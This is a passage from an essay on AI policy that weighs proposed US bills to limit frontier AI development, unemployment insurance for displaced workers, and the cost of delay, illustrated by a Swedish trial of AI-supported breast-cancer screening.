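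Schiff's MONITOR Act would instead require the government's approval before a company releases an advanced model. A third bill, the FRONTIER Act, has no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. Another Republican, Representative Nathaniel Moran, argues that his party should offer voters safeguards that still let the country move fast. Voters want the next president to support a slowdown, according to a poll by Transformer, the publication that Hashim and colleagues write for.

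Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed. At METR's rate, time horizons would double five times in that time, becoming 32 times as long. The limits would also need a reliable measure of capability. If different reasonable assumptions can more than double or halve a model's time horizon, a company could easily dispute whether it had broken the law. A limit on inputs, such as computing power, would be easier to check, but companies could still improve their models with better methods.

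A limit on development would not stop employers from using the AI that already exists. If firms are years behind what current models can do, job losses could keep rising for a long time after progress slowed. Lehr and Restrepo object that slower invention keeps useful technology expensive for everyone, and this objection also applies to a limit on AI development.

Development and deployment are harder to separate inside AI companies, because the companies use their own models for research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) describes METR's investigation of Anthropic, which found that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. METR thinks automated research is the main reason progress is still this fast, though the public version of its report leaves out most of the evidence. If this is right and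 the effect grows, workers and governments will have less and less time to prepare for each new advance. The SAFE AI Act would cover this use by having government evaluators test models before companies deploy them internally.

### Full speed with better insurance

Costinot and Werning's argument about trade suggests the alternative of letting AI spread and paying the people it harms. Generous unemployment benefits may have softened the harm from job losses in Hungary and in some American states, which gives this approach some support.

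Insurance has an advantage if nobody knows how fast AI will spread. A government that delays AI has to guess the right pace, and may choose one that is too fast or too slow. Spending on benefits stays low if few people lose their jobs and rises automatically if many do, but the programme has to exist before the layoffs start. In most American states, unemployment benefits last for at most 26 weeks, which is too short for someone who has to learn a new trade. Health insurance that does not depend on employment would protect people however quickly they lost their jobs.

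The mathematicians' comments suggest that money cannot replace everything work provides. Financial support for displaced workers would also be hard to fund if job losses became very large. Beraja and Zorzi's estimate of the cost was already high, even though the displaced workers in their model eventually found other jobs. If AI left people with no other jobs to move to, they might need support for life. AI's owners might earn enough to pay for this support through taxes, but the government would have to be able to collect those taxes.

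### What delay would cost

The harm from delaying AI depends on what people would use it for. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of breast-cancer screening with about 106,000 Swedish women. Screening detected 73.8 percent of cancers when two radiologists read each scan, which is the usual method, and 80.5 percent when radiologists had help from AI, with no increase in false alarms. So for every 1,000 women with breast cancer in a screening programme, doctors would miss about 67 more cancers at screening if AI were delayed.

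This does not mean that 67 more women would die, because doctors would find many of the cancers later and still treat them in time, and some would never have caused harm. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance. Still, earlier treatment can save lives, and slowing this use of AI would do little for workers. In interim results, AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent, which would help a hospital short of radiologists without forcing anyone out.

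A general tax on AI would make this kind of screening more expensive, along with every other use of AI. A limit on frontier models probably would not affect it, because the trial used a specialised system for reading scans. Limits on deployment in particular occupations could also leave it unaffected.

The trial took more than four years. Women joined in 2021 and 2022, and the full results came out in January 2026. This deliberate delay meant that other women went without a method that turned out to be better, but it let health services learn that the method worked before they relied on it. Employers could run a similar trial to find out whether the speed of AI adoption harms their staff. A company with 40 offices could introduce the same AI system within one year in 20 of them, chosen at random, and over four years in the rest. It could measure the wellbeing of everyone who worked there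 at the start, including those who left, and compare the two groups after all the offices had made the same change.
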